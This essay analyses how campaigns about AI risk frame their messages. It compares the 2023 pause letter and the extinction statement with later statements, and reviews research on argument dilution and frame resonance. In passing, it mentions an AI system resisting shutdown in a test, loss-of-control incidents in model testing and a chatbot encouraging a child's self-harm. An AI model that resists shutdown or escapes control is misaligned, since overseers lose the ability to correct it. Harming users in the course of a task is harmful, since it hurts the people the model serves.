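- On jobs, the letter asked about automating all of them. The newsletter was concerned with artists whose work companies had used without payment, and with workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT.
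- On safety, the letter asked about losing control of civilization. The newsletter pointed to security flaws that were already leaking confidential details from chatbots.

This suggests that an umbrella message may not win over a neighbouring movement just by listing its issues. The critics and the letter covered the same categories of harm but differed on the causes. The critics blamed companies that deploy flawed products and underpay people, while the main danger in the letter was the next, stronger model. As the newsletter pointed out, a pause on training that model does nothing about harms from models already in use.

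The Future of Life Institute's defence of its letter came closer to what the critics wanted than the letter had. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) lists discrimination and bias, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour, weapons and environmental damage as harms that AI systems of any capacity create, and describes present and future dangers as "not mutually exclusive challenges." The critics' reply might have been gentler if the letter had included that list. It might equally have been as harsh, because the critics also objected to the premise that machines would soon rival human minds, which no list of present harms would have removed.

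### The critics of the statement

The extinction statement drew the same complaint. On the day it came out, Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted a tweet in which Bender compared the signatories to the villains in *Scooby-Doo*, who point at a monster to distract people from what they are doing. Bender said the signatories were hiding data theft, energy use, bias and pollution of the information ecosystem. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published by the research group fast.ai, argued that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent, and that people misusing AI would do damage long before any rogue system could. It added that the industry leaders who had signed were best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power.

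Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once. In the center's press release, he said that industry and governments should confront the threat to human existence while dealing with immediate risks such as malicious use and misinformation. The release also calls it crucial to address harms people already feel. The one-sentence statement was therefore a single-harm message, but people who also read the accompanying text got something like an umbrella message.

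Brauner and Chan (2023), two academics who had helped to write the statement and collect signatures, replied at greater length in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They pointed out that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry, which weakens the suggestion that the statement was a marketing ploy but doesn't rule out that motive for the executives. They answered the charge of distraction by arguing that present and future harms have common causes, because developers cannot reliably make AI do what they intend and competition pushes organisations to deploy it too soon. One of their examples was a health system that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. Common causes are the sort of plausible connection that Gerhards and Rucht thought a broad frame needs. However, this argument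 appeared ten weeks after the statement, in a magazine essay that probably reached far fewer people.

Some people also accused Musk, who had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, of using the letter to try to slow his competitors. Tegmark called this "hilarious" and said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

Both texts therefore drew both charges. Only the letter mentioned propaganda and jobs, and doing so gave it no visible protection. The letter is a weak test of umbrella messages in general, because it left out bias and treated the other present harms as future ones. It is stronger evidence against covering present harms half-heartedly, which risks irritating the people the message is supposed to include. Researchers have since run experiments on the separate question of whether extinction warnings distract the public from present harms.

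### Rethink Priorities' polls

The researchers and executives who argued over these texts were not typical of the public. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly polls attitudes to AI, showed the extinction statement to 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

People could agree with the statement without thinking much about AI. An estimated 68% of the public worried only a little, or not at all, about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, compared with 71% in April, before the statement existed. An estimated half of the public would put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 15% or more, but the most common answer was about 1%. The pollsters warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support particular policies.

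For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. In that sample, 31.2% disagreed with the statement. Of those, 36% said that other priorities mattered more (often climate change), 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet. The complaint about priorities therefore came from roughly one respondent in nine.

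Many of them objected to the sentence's comparison of AI with dangers such as nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Rethink Priorities suggested that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but noted that people could reject the comparison and still worry about AI. Advocates can drop the comparison without adding other AI harms to the message, so this objection is not an argument for an umbrella message.

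A message that combines several AI harms has a better chance with people who gave other answers. Some who dismissed extinction were concerned about other dangers, such as governments using AI on their own citizens. People who said "not yet" might respond to harms that are already happening. But someone who wants climate change to come first could find five AI harms no more urgent than one, and someone persuaded by the danger of deepfakes has not necessarily accepted any claim about extinction.

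The organisation had also asked about a pause in an April 2023 survey of 2,444 US adults. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, used it to estimate that 51% supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. Support for a pause did not vary by party, but Democrats were more supportive than others of a federal AI regulator.

The gap between 59% in June and 51% in April does not show that the narrow message was more popular, because the two polls differed in several ways. The April question was about a policy, and the June question was about whether a risk deserved priority. In April, the pollsters told respondents that some technology leaders had signed a letter for the pause and that others disagreed, while in June they presented only the statement. The polls also used different samples and were six weeks apart, with news about AI in between.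 The April question did not test the letter's four questions about harm.

YouGov polling had found 58–61% support for a similar pause. Elsey and Moss thought their more neutral wording might explain their lower figure. If so, changing the description of the pause can move support by seven to ten points, about as much as the gap in support between the pause and the extinction statement.

The pause letter and the extinction statement differ both in the harms they mention and in whether they request a pause, so comparing support for them cannot separate the effects of these two differences. A fair test would randomly assign people from one sample to four groups. Two groups would read about extinction alone, and two would read about extinction, propaganda and job loss. In each pair, only one group would also see a request for a six-month pause.

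### Later statements, 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute designed its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 differently from its 2023 letter. The preamble first acknowledges that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, then lists concerns in ascending order, ending with "even potential human extinction". The statement drops the letter's seven governance measures and six-month limit and demands only a prohibition.

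Signatories could give their own reasons for signing. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) includes some of them. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that grooms children and makes money from advertising, while Stuart Russell wrote about the chance of human extinction. Allowing different reasons is convenient for a coalition, but it leaves some doubt about whether everyone had the same thing in mind.

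Signatories disagreed about what to call the demand. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Brevity alone does not guarantee a clear message if signatories can disagree about a sentence that short.

Several statements from 2026 make a single request. Employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. In Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, online creators call for a global slowdown through international agreements. Their two-sentence statement mentions only loss of control, but the rest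 of the web page also lists fakes, scams, damaged elections and the influence of algorithms on children. The Center for AI Safety, whose own 2023 statement named one harm, is delivering these signatures to lawmakers.

| Text | Harms named | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, job loss, replacement by machines, loss of control | Six-month pause, followed by a list of other measures | 27,565 by 5 May 2023 |
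| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | Nothing specific | More than 350 at launch |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Several in the preamble, ending with extinction | Prohibition until two conditions are met | Almost 65,000 soon after launch |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI progress outrunning control | US support for tools to slow down | 1,386 employees of AI companies |
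| Team Human, 2026 | Loss of control, with present harms further down the page | Global slowdown by agreement | Members of the public, led by online creators |

*Pacing the Frontier* helps explain the 2023 letter and statement. It focuses on one danger, as the extinction statement did, and makes a specific request, as the pause letter did. It requests the ability to slow down, which is much less than an actual slowdown. Well over a thousand people inside the industry signed it, so they will evidently support a policy publicly if it does not require their own employer to stop first.

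*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared around Anthropic's public offering, also drew a broad range of signatories, but did so by criticising one company. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that the company admits could concentrate power and escape human control. Its signatories include Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of such predictions. They could agree about the company despite disagreeing about extinction, which fits Ketelaars's finding that a specific culprit helps a frame resonate.

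### Signatures, coverage and policy

The pause letter drew many times more signatures than the extinction statement, but the two organisations were counting different things. The Future of Life Institute opened its letter to the public, while the Center for AI Safety sought out prominent people and confirmed each by email or personal contact. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 names on the pause letter at the outset. Some of the early ones were false, which Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* called an embarrassment for a group worried about AI-powered deception. Both prominent people and members of the public signed the later superintelligence statement. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted just over 700 signatories on the first day, and the Future of Life Institute had almost 65,000 soon afterwards.

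All three texts got plenty of press attention, much of it focused on who had signed them. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is typical. In 2023 the news was that the people building AI were warning about it. The 22-word extinction statement would have received little attention if 350 unknown teachers had signed it instead, however good the wording.

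The letter failed in its main policy aim, since the leading laboratories did not adopt the six-month pause. The institute claimed some indirect effects in its FAQs. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO used the letter to urge governments to move faster on its AI ethics principles. The center's request is doubtful evidence that the letter persuaded anyone, because the center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed it. UNESCO's appeal is better evidence, though UNESCO was promoting an existing programme.

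The extinction statement made no policy request that could succeed or fail. The White House meeting and Altman's Senate testimony both came before it, so it cannot have caused them. Its lasting use has been to show that experts take the risk seriously. In 2026 ControlAI, the campaign group behind *Superintelligent AI*, still leads with the claim that top experts put AI's extinction risk "on par with nuclear war", and follows it with a demand to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI has in effect added the remedy that Hendrycks left out, and can do so because the original signatories never had to agree on one.

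Later events show that the right messenger and timing can draw wide attention to a warning without an open letter. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote online that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows 24.1 million views for one of the posts. Coxon told readers that this was "not a marketing stunt". Executives had faced the same suspicion in 2023, but Coxon had just quit, which made the denial easier to believe. Other insiders followed with their own warnings. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

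Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the urgency required practical solutions. By then politicians could cite events as well as warnings. According to the Cato Institute (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that summer to ask for a pause, basing his case on loss-of-control incidents during tests of AI models and on a Stanford team's use of AI to help synthesise new viruses.

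## How adding harms to a list changes the judged seriousness of the worst one

Dan Hendrycks feared that a long list of remedies would weaken the extinction statement. Psychologists who study the dilution effect have tested a related idea, that adding weak facts or reasons to strong ones makes people's judgements less extreme. If this holds for AI, an advocate who warns about biased loan software and deepfakes as well as extinction could alarm an audience less than one who warns only about extinction.

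### Useless facts about a student

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the effect in 1981, in experiments that Tetlock and Boettger (1989) summarise in *Accountability*. Participants predicted a student's grades. They predicted high grades if they knew only that he studied 31 hours a week, and low grades if they knew only that he studied 3. When the researchers added facts that other people had judged completely irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept, the predictions moved towards the middle.

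Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* describes a similar pair of students from Zukier's work. Tim and Tom both study 31 hours a week, but the description of Tom adds that he has a brother and two sisters, visits his grandparents every three months and once went on a blind date. People expected Tim to have significantly better grades.

Researchers disagree about why the grandparents matter. Nisbett and his co-authors thought people compare the student with their mental picture of a high achiever, so each detail that isn't in the picture makes the match worse. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to listeners assuming that the grandparents are relevant, because people in ordinary conversation mention things for a reason. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the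 result depends on how typical the extra details are of the sort of person described. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* challenges the idea that people combine the evidence badly.

Peters and Rothbart's version implies that a story about an AI system resisting shutdown in a test might not dilute an extinction warning at all, because it fits the picture of a technology escaping control. A story about software that can't assess a loan application fits that picture badly, so it would be more likely to dilute the warning.

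Tetlock and Boettger ran an experiment with 160 students, some of whom expected to have to justify their predictions. Those students let irrelevant facts dilute their judgement more than the others did, but they also responded more to additional relevant facts, such as that the student they were judging found his courses extremely interesting. A legislator who must defend a vote is in a similar position. An advocate with time to tell that legislator one more thing would probably do better to offer a second piece of evidence for the same danger than a fact about something else.

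### Anderson's averaging model

Present harms are not like house plants, because they are relevant to whether AI is dangerous. To see why a relevant but milder harm could still lower the overall judgement, it helps to use a formula from the psychologist Norman Anderson, who proposed that people form impressions by taking a weighted average:

J = (w₀s₀ + Σ wᵢsᵢ) / (w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

- J is the listener's overall judgement, in this case how serious the dangers of AI are on a scale from 0 to 10.
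- s₀ is the listener's impression before hearing the message, and w₀ is the weight they give it.
- sᵢ is how serious the listener finds harm number i, and wᵢ is the weight they give that harm.
- Σ means adding up over all the harms in the message.

Dividing by the total weight makes this an average. If listeners added up the scores instead, every additional harm would make the list seem more serious.

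Suppose a listener starts with an impression of 5, gives everything equal weight, and scores extinction at 10.

| Message | Calculation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction alone | (5 + 10) / 2 | 7.5 |
| Extinction plus harms scored 6 and 4 | (5 + 10 + 6 + 4) / 4 | 6.25 |
| Extinction plus one harm scored 8 | (5 + 10 + 8) / 3 | 7.67 |

Adding two milder harms to a message about extinction risk makes listeners judge extinction as less serious, but adding one fairly grave harm makes it seem slightly more serious, even though they consider that harm less serious than extinction.

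Let J be the listener's current judgement and W the total weight behind it, including the starting impression. Adding a harm with weight w and score s gives a new judgement of (WJ + ws) / (W + w), which is a change of w(s − J) / (W + w). The weights are positive, so the change has the same sign as s − J. An added harm therefore raises the judgement only if the listener scores it above their current average. In the example, the average is 7.5, so adding the harm scored 8 raises it.

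The same list can also affect people differently. Someone who is already worried about AI and starts at 9 would reach 9.5 after hearing about extinction alone, and adding the harm scored 8 would bring them back down to 9. Someone who starts at 1 would reach only 5.5 after hearing about extinction, and adding even a harm scored 6 would raise that slightly. On this model, umbrella messages work best on people who have given AI little thought or think it harmless, provided they take the extinction claim seriously when they hear it.

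### Minor side effects in drug advertisements

The best evidence on relevant but weak items comes from drug advertising. American rules require drug companies to list serious side effects in their advertisements along with common ones, many of which are trivial. In *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) tested whether including the trivial ones makes a drug seem safer, in six experiments with 3,059 Americans.

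In the first study, 804 people listened to a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78-second version, and half heard a 75-second version that left out the side effects nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the longer list rated the side effects as less severe overall. The researchers then tried print advertisements, a one-page table of a drug's benefits and harms, and a made-up sleeping pill. The ratings below are averages out of 7. The last column gives the effect size d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary.

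| Drug and format | Serious side effects only | Minor ones added | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio commercial | 5.62 | 5.43 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 4.41 | 4.09 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, one-page table | 5.74 | 5.33 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, advertisement text | 5.47 | 5.13 | 0.30 |
| Xylopinol (invented), side effects only | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

Pooling these experiments with a sixth gave a small effect (d = 0.285, 95% interval 0.203 to 0.366). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw only the serious side effects would give the higher severity rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the minor ones made no difference. The effect appeared in every experiment, but a pooled estimate of a team's own experiments is weaker evidence than replications by other teams.

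The drops in the table are 3% to 7% of the rating scale. In the worked example, which weighted the harms equally, the judgement fell by 12.5% of the scale after the listener heard about two milder harms. Equal weighting therefore probably exaggerates the danger to an umbrella message. People seem to give dry mouth some weight, but much less than they give suicidal thoughts.

Sivanathan and Kakkar tested whether the result arose because people stop listening during a long list. They asked the Cymbalta listeners to recall the major side effects, and those who had heard the full list remembered more of them than those who had heard the short one, 3.18 on average compared with 2.78. People who remembered more side effects rated the drug as more dangerous if they had heard the short version, but memory made no difference to the rating among those who had heard the full version. This suggests that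 an AI campaign should not judge its message only by what people remember, because someone could repeat the extinction claim accurately after hearing five harms and still be less worried than someone who heard that claim alone.

The order of the items didn't seem to matter either. In a separate test, the researchers put the minor side effects before or after the major ones and found no significant difference in judged severity. The ascending order of concerns in the 2025 superintelligence statement may be good style, but these results give little reason to think it prevents dilution.

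The invented sleeping pill had four major side effects (memory loss, depression, severe liver problems and suicidal thoughts) and two minor ones (headache and dry mouth). Visual emphasis kept the minor ones from changing the drug's rating. A third group saw all six, with the major ones in large, bold, red type, and rated the drug at 5.84, almost exactly the same as people who saw only the major ones.

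In the formula, emphasis gives the serious items more weight. If the listener in the worked example gives extinction three times the weight of anything else, the message that also mentions harms scored 6 and 4 comes to (5 + 30 + 6 + 4) / 6, which is 7.5 again. A speaker can't use red type but can spend most of a speech on one danger and mention the others briefly. Team Human's web page similarly puts present harms below the statement.

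The drug experiments kept the description of the serious side effects constant and only added or removed minor ones. The invented five-harm message also shortens the description of the worst harm, giving extinction half a sentence, whereas the extinction message is mostly about extinction. An advocate with half a minute has to cut something to make room for the other harms, so the extinction claim loses explanation and also has to share the audience's attention.

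### Whether lower severity changes what people do

Sivanathan and Kakkar also asked how attractive the drugs were, through questions about effectiveness, price and how likely people would be to buy them. If minor side effects make a drug seem safer, more people should want it. The researchers reported no direct effect on attractiveness in three of the five experiments in the table, and only an indirect effect in the other two. An indirect effect means that the longer list lowered judged severity, and people who judged a drug less severe tended to find it more attractive. It doesn't mean that the group who saw the longer list liked the drug more on average.

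The researchers concluded that the full list helps to market drugs, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on severity. With AI, too, there are many reasons why thinking the dangers serious might not lead people to support a law. A voter could think AI only moderately dangerous and still support testing before release because it sounds cheap and sensible. Another could be terrified of extinction but oppose a ban because they expect China to ignore it.

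Some smaller experiments did find effects on people's intentions. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *“Top 10” reasons*, compared ten-reason lists from real public health and civic campaigns with versions that kept only the strongest reasons. The first list, from the US National Institutes of Health, gave reasons to quit smoking that ranged from heart attacks to better-smelling clothes. Among 34 smokers, those who read only the two strongest reasons rated the consequences of smoking at 6.39 out of 7 and their inclination to quit at 5.36. Those who read all ten gave ratings of 4.80 and 3.90.

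This list is closer to an AI campaign than a drug advertisement is, because it was meant to frighten people into acting. The effect is very large, but the sample is very small, and averaging alone doesn't easily explain the result. The staff who took the survey, including non-smokers, rated the eight weaker reasons at 5.79 on average when they saw them one at a time. If people start from 6.39 and average in items worth 5.79, the result can't fall below 5.79, yet the smokers' rating fell to 4.80. Perhaps smokers rate those eight reasons lower than their colleagues do, or perhaps 34 people are too few to measure the drop accurately.

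Weaver and colleagues found the same pattern among 107 students who read either three or ten reasons to vote. Their stated likelihood of voting was 6.25 out of 7 after the short list and 5.54 after the long one. In another study, 54 students who wanted to be fit read reasons to exercise. Those who enjoy thinking things through had stronger intentions to exercise after three reasons than after ten, while the others had slightly stronger intentions after ten, though that difference was too small to mean much. Only about 5–7% of the students the researchers emailed for these two studies replied.

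### Why campaigners write long lists anyway

*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) found that audiences average the items in a package into a single impression of the whole. Presenters instead consider the items one at a time and add each one that seems good enough.

In the most relevant of their seven studies, Weaver and colleagues asked 29 government employees to choose a penalty that would discourage littering. Twenty-five preferred a $750 fine plus two hours of community service to a $750 fine alone. The researchers then showed each of 112 students one of the two penalties and asked how severe it seemed. The students rated the fine alone at 5.83 out of 7, but rated the heavier penalty, the fine with community service, at 5.22.

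In the same study, prospective hotel guests were willing to pay less for a room when an advertisement added a three-star restaurant to a five-star pool. When the restaurant also had five stars, they offered slightly more than for the pool alone. That increase was far from statistically significant, and the test involved only about 20 people, but it fits the rule that an addition hurts when it is weaker than what is already there.

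Coalitions are likely to make this mistake. When several groups draft a statement together, each can point to a real harm that its own members care about, and nobody wants to tell the others that their harm isn't bad enough. Every item deserves inclusion when judged on its own. Weaver and her co-authors found that presenters predicted the audience's reaction better when prompted to consider the big picture, so it may help to have someone who didn't help draft the statement read the whole text and give it a single overall rating.

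Comparing two drafts side by side may not show how the public will judge them. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia report four studies in which people averaged the items in a package when they saw it alone, but added them when they saw two packages together. A campaign manager or focus group comparing a one-harm leaflet with a five-harm leaflet will therefore tend to prefer the longer one. The public will usually see only one, so a useful test has to show each version to different people.

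### When more arguments persuade

Other research found that longer lists of arguments were more persuasive. The Rotman School of Management describes an experiment in which people imagined they were jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from each side. The more arguments the prosecution had, the guiltier they thought the defendant was, and more defence arguments made them think the defendant less guilty.

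Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 work helps to explain why both kinds of result occur. Students read either three strong arguments or nine specious ones for making everyone at their university sit a comprehensive exam. One specious argument claimed that exempting undergraduates was like racial discrimination. The three strong arguments were more persuasive when the exam might begin the next year, but the nine specious ones were more persuasive when it was ten years away. Students with nothing at stake seem to have used the number of arguments as a shortcut for judging the case. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites the same work for the finding that such readers agreed more with nine arguments than with three.

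Attentive people don't dislike long messages as such. In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), readers with a personal stake in the topic were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, while the number made little difference to other readers. This seems to conflict with the idea that only inattentive people respond to quantity, unless the involved readers were responding to what the extra arguments said. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes an experiment in which researchers made the topic matter to students by letting them vote on their final exam questions. It compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three, and the number had no significant overall effect.

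The effect of listing several AI harms depends largely on how closely the audience is listening. Many people told Rethink Priorities that they worried little about AI in their daily lives. They may hear five harms and conclude that the concern must have some basis, but they are also the least likely to call a member of Congress. People who might call are more likely to be paying attention, and for them a weak fifth item could hurt the message more than it helps.

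In most of these experiments, the extra arguments also supported a single proposal or verdict, so they resemble extra evidence for the extinction claim more than extra harms. For example, a message giving nine reasons to fear loss of control would be long but would still cover only one harm.

### Three claims or four

Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson have suggested an upper limit of three claims in an advertisement. Jacob (2014), in *The power of three is the most persuasive*, reports their finding that three claims persuade people, while a fourth makes them sceptical and reverses the good impression. Wharton@Work's *For Effective Persuasion, Turn the Focus off of Yourself* (2014) gives the same account. This mechanism differs from averaging because even a fourth claim as strong as the first three could backfire, by making people notice that someone is trying to persuade them.

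The limit doesn't apply when the audience thinks the source has no motive to persuade, according to CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm*. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reports a replication of the effect, but only among people who weren't picturing the product. The claims Shu and Carlson tested were favourable, like those a company makes about its own shampoo. People may be more forgiving of a list of four dangers than of four such claims.

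Rinaldo's *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard* cites a 2025 paper by Bergman and colleagues, which found that giving many arguments makes a speaker seem both more expert and more intent on persuading. The balance between these effects may depend on who is speaking. An unknown volunteer with a clipboard may need much more help to seem expert than a researcher who has just resigned from an AI company. The volunteer's audience also already knows that this is a campaign, so a longer list may not make the volunteer seem much more intent on persuading them.

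Mixing different kinds of reasons may also make people wary. Influence at Work describes an experiment in which a charity appeal gave either two selfish reasons to donate, two altruistic reasons, or all four. People who saw all four were much less willing to give, and follow-up questions suggested that they had noticed an attempt to influence them. The experiment didn't separate the effect of giving more reasons from the effect of mixing them. A message that combines AI harms often does both, since "it will take your job" appeals to self-interest and "it could end humanity" appeals to concern for everyone.

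### What carries over to AI

None of the dilution experiments asked people whether the worst item seemed less bad. Sivanathan and Kakkar's participants rated a drug's side effects as a whole, so they may have found suicidal thoughts just as alarming whether or not dry mouth was also listed. Likewise, people who hear the five-harm message might fear extinction as much as those who hear about extinction alone, but still rate AI as a whole as less dangerous. That would matter to a campaign for a general AI regulator, which needs people to be worried about AI overall. It might matter less to a campaign for a ban on superintelligence, if people think only about superintelligence when they answer.

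Present harms also vary in how serious people find them. Few parents would consider a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide as minor as dry mouth. Many would score it well above 7.5, and by the averaging rule, adding it would then strengthen the message in the worked example. People who have been refused a loan might score biased loan decisions higher than people who haven't. So the rule favours leaving out harms that a particular audience finds only mildly troubling, rather than limiting every message to a single harm.

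Averaging may depend on people seeing the items as belonging together. Weaver, Hock and Garcia suggest that people might add instead if the reasons were put on separate pages or spaced out over time, though they had not tested this. If they are right, advocates face a trade-off. A broad frame needs the plausible connection that Gerhards and Rucht described, but the same connection may lead listeners to average the harms into one overall impression. Berlin's separate leaflets partly avoided this problem.

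Everything so far assumes that extinction is the strongest item on the list, but it may be the weakest for people who doubt it. Surveys find that the public considers extinction less likely than present harms. The drug experiments don't test this case, because participants had no particular reason to doubt the side effects. Suppose a listener's worry starts at 5 and is averaged with their score for each harm mentioned. They score harm to children at 8, job loss at 7, and extinction, which they think is nonsense, at 2. A message about children and jobs brings this listener to 6.67, and adding extinction lowers that to 5.5. For an otherwise identical listener who scores extinction at 10, adding it raises worry to 7.5. With these invented numbers, adding extinction raises an audience's average worry only if nearly six in ten people believe it.

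Someone who doubts the extinction claim might also give it no weight, which would leave the judgement at 6.67. But the people who were told that a student kept plants marked the student down for it, even though they could have ignored that fact.

Including extinction in the list could weaken the message more than averaging would. Weaver, Hock and Garcia point out that a specious argument can make people distrust whoever uses it and so question that person's other arguments. A listener who finds extinction absurd may decide that the speaker exaggerates, and then take less seriously the claims about children and jobs, which they would have accepted from someone else.

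## Whether present harms make extinction claims more believable

A listener who finds the claim about extinction absurd may stop trusting the same speaker about harms to children and jobs. But someone who knows that a chatbot has harmed a teenager might be more willing to believe that its makers could lose control of a much more powerful system. Sociologists have a fairly detailed account of what makes a claim believable to an audience, which helps in judging which effect is more likely.

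### The six parts of frame resonance

Benford and Snow divide frame resonance into six parts. The first three in the table concern whether people believe a frame, and the last three concern how closely it relates to their lives.

| Part | What an audience might ask |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Do the speaker's claims fit together, and fit what the speaker does? |
| Empirical credibility | Can the speaker point to events that look like evidence? |
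| Credibility of the speaker | Does this person know the subject and have the standing to talk about it? |
| Centrality | Is this about the things I care about most? |
| Fit with experience (experiential commensurability) | Does it match what I've seen myself? |
| Fit with cultural stories (narrative fidelity) | Does it resemble stories I already know? |

Benford and Snow offer most of this as hypothesis. They found no direct test of how much centrality matters, and they don't say how much each part counts, so their account can't be used to predict whether a frame that is strong on four parts and weak on two will succeed.

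### Whether people believe it

An advocate who says that AI could kill everyone and asks for a ban is being consistent, but a chief executive who says so while training the next model has an apparent inconsistency to explain. Adding present harms to the message gives listeners more to compare. They may notice the apparent contradiction between inept loan software and an all-powerful machine, and they may also look for contradictions between the listed harms and the group's own conduct. Benford and Snow cite Johnson's study of Operation Rescue, an anti-abortion group that called its protests non-violent but used tactics that broke with traditional non-violent philosophy, which hurt its chances of wider support. An AI group that complains about lost jobs but uses a chatbot to write its leaflets would be making a similar, smaller mistake.

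Empirical credibility doesn't require a claim to be true. One of Benford and Snow's examples is Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves because they believed that a spacecraft behind a real comet would take them to heaven. Benford and Snow suggest that a frame gains credibility and appeal with each added piece of evidence that people find believable. Human extinction has no precedent, yet many people already take it seriously. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of it.

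Indirect evidence can help too. During China's democracy movement of 1989, students pointed to Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union to show that similar reforms were possible at home. Present harms could do the same for the extinction claim, but each supports a different part of it. The claim needs AI to become extremely capable, and it needs the people who make AI to fail to control it:

- Job loss supports the first point, because employers replace people with software that can do the work.
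- A chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm supports the second, because its makers didn't want that.
- Biased loan software also supports the second, but it undermines the first by making AI look stupid.
- Deepfakes support the first a little. They don't support the second, since the software is doing what its user asked.

These differences matter because people doubt the claim for different reasons. Among the 342 people who told Rethink Priorities in 2023 why they disagreed with the extinction statement, 8.8% said that AI would stay under human control, often because it only does what people program it to do. The chatbot example is a good answer to them. Another respondent wrote that they couldn't even get Siri to take dictation reliably. That comment is now out of date, and someone who still thinks AI is this limited would probably learn more from hearing about jobs than about biased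 software, which might only confirm their opinion.

The speaker's credibility matters more when listeners can't check a claim for themselves. Disarmament groups in the 1980s used former members of the defence establishment as speakers, including Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg. The nearest equivalents for AI are the people who build it, but many of them still profit from it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can also promote AI by presenting it to customers and investors as powerful. Mentioning present harms might reduce this suspicion, because sellers rarely volunteer their product's faults, such as wrong loan decisions. However, a longer list of harms takes speakers further from what they know. A computer scientist who is worth listening to on loss of control, for example, has no special knowledge of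 child psychology or the labour market.

### How closely it touches their lives

People seem to give extinction a higher priority when they consider it alone than when they compare it with other issues. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from any cause should be society's very highest priority, and 62.7% agreed. A second group of 251 ranked it among eight issues. On average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

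Advocates often reply that even a small chance of extinction justifies a large effort. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, defends this as a basic rule of risk management: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. The public seems to require a much higher probability than Price would. The median American in the first group put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. Coleman and colleagues also gave some people 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying a risk's likelihood by its harm. Those people gave extinction no higher priority than an untrained group did, and their median estimate of its likelihood was lower, at 5% compared with 12%.

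Harm to children and job loss are related to education and poverty, two of the issues that people ranked highest. An umbrella message would therefore include something that matters more to most people than extinction. Extinction itself wouldn't necessarily rise in the ranking, because a parent could care a lot about the message for its sentence on chatbots and still rank human extinction sixth.

The extinction claim on its own looks weakest in how well it fits people's experience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons why campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate compounding growth and so don't expect AI to improve as fast as it might, and they have nothing in their own lives to compare extinction with. Present harms can provide that comparison,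 at least for people who have experienced one. Many others know AI as a chatbot that helped with an email, which fits neither the extinction claim nor the claims about present harms.

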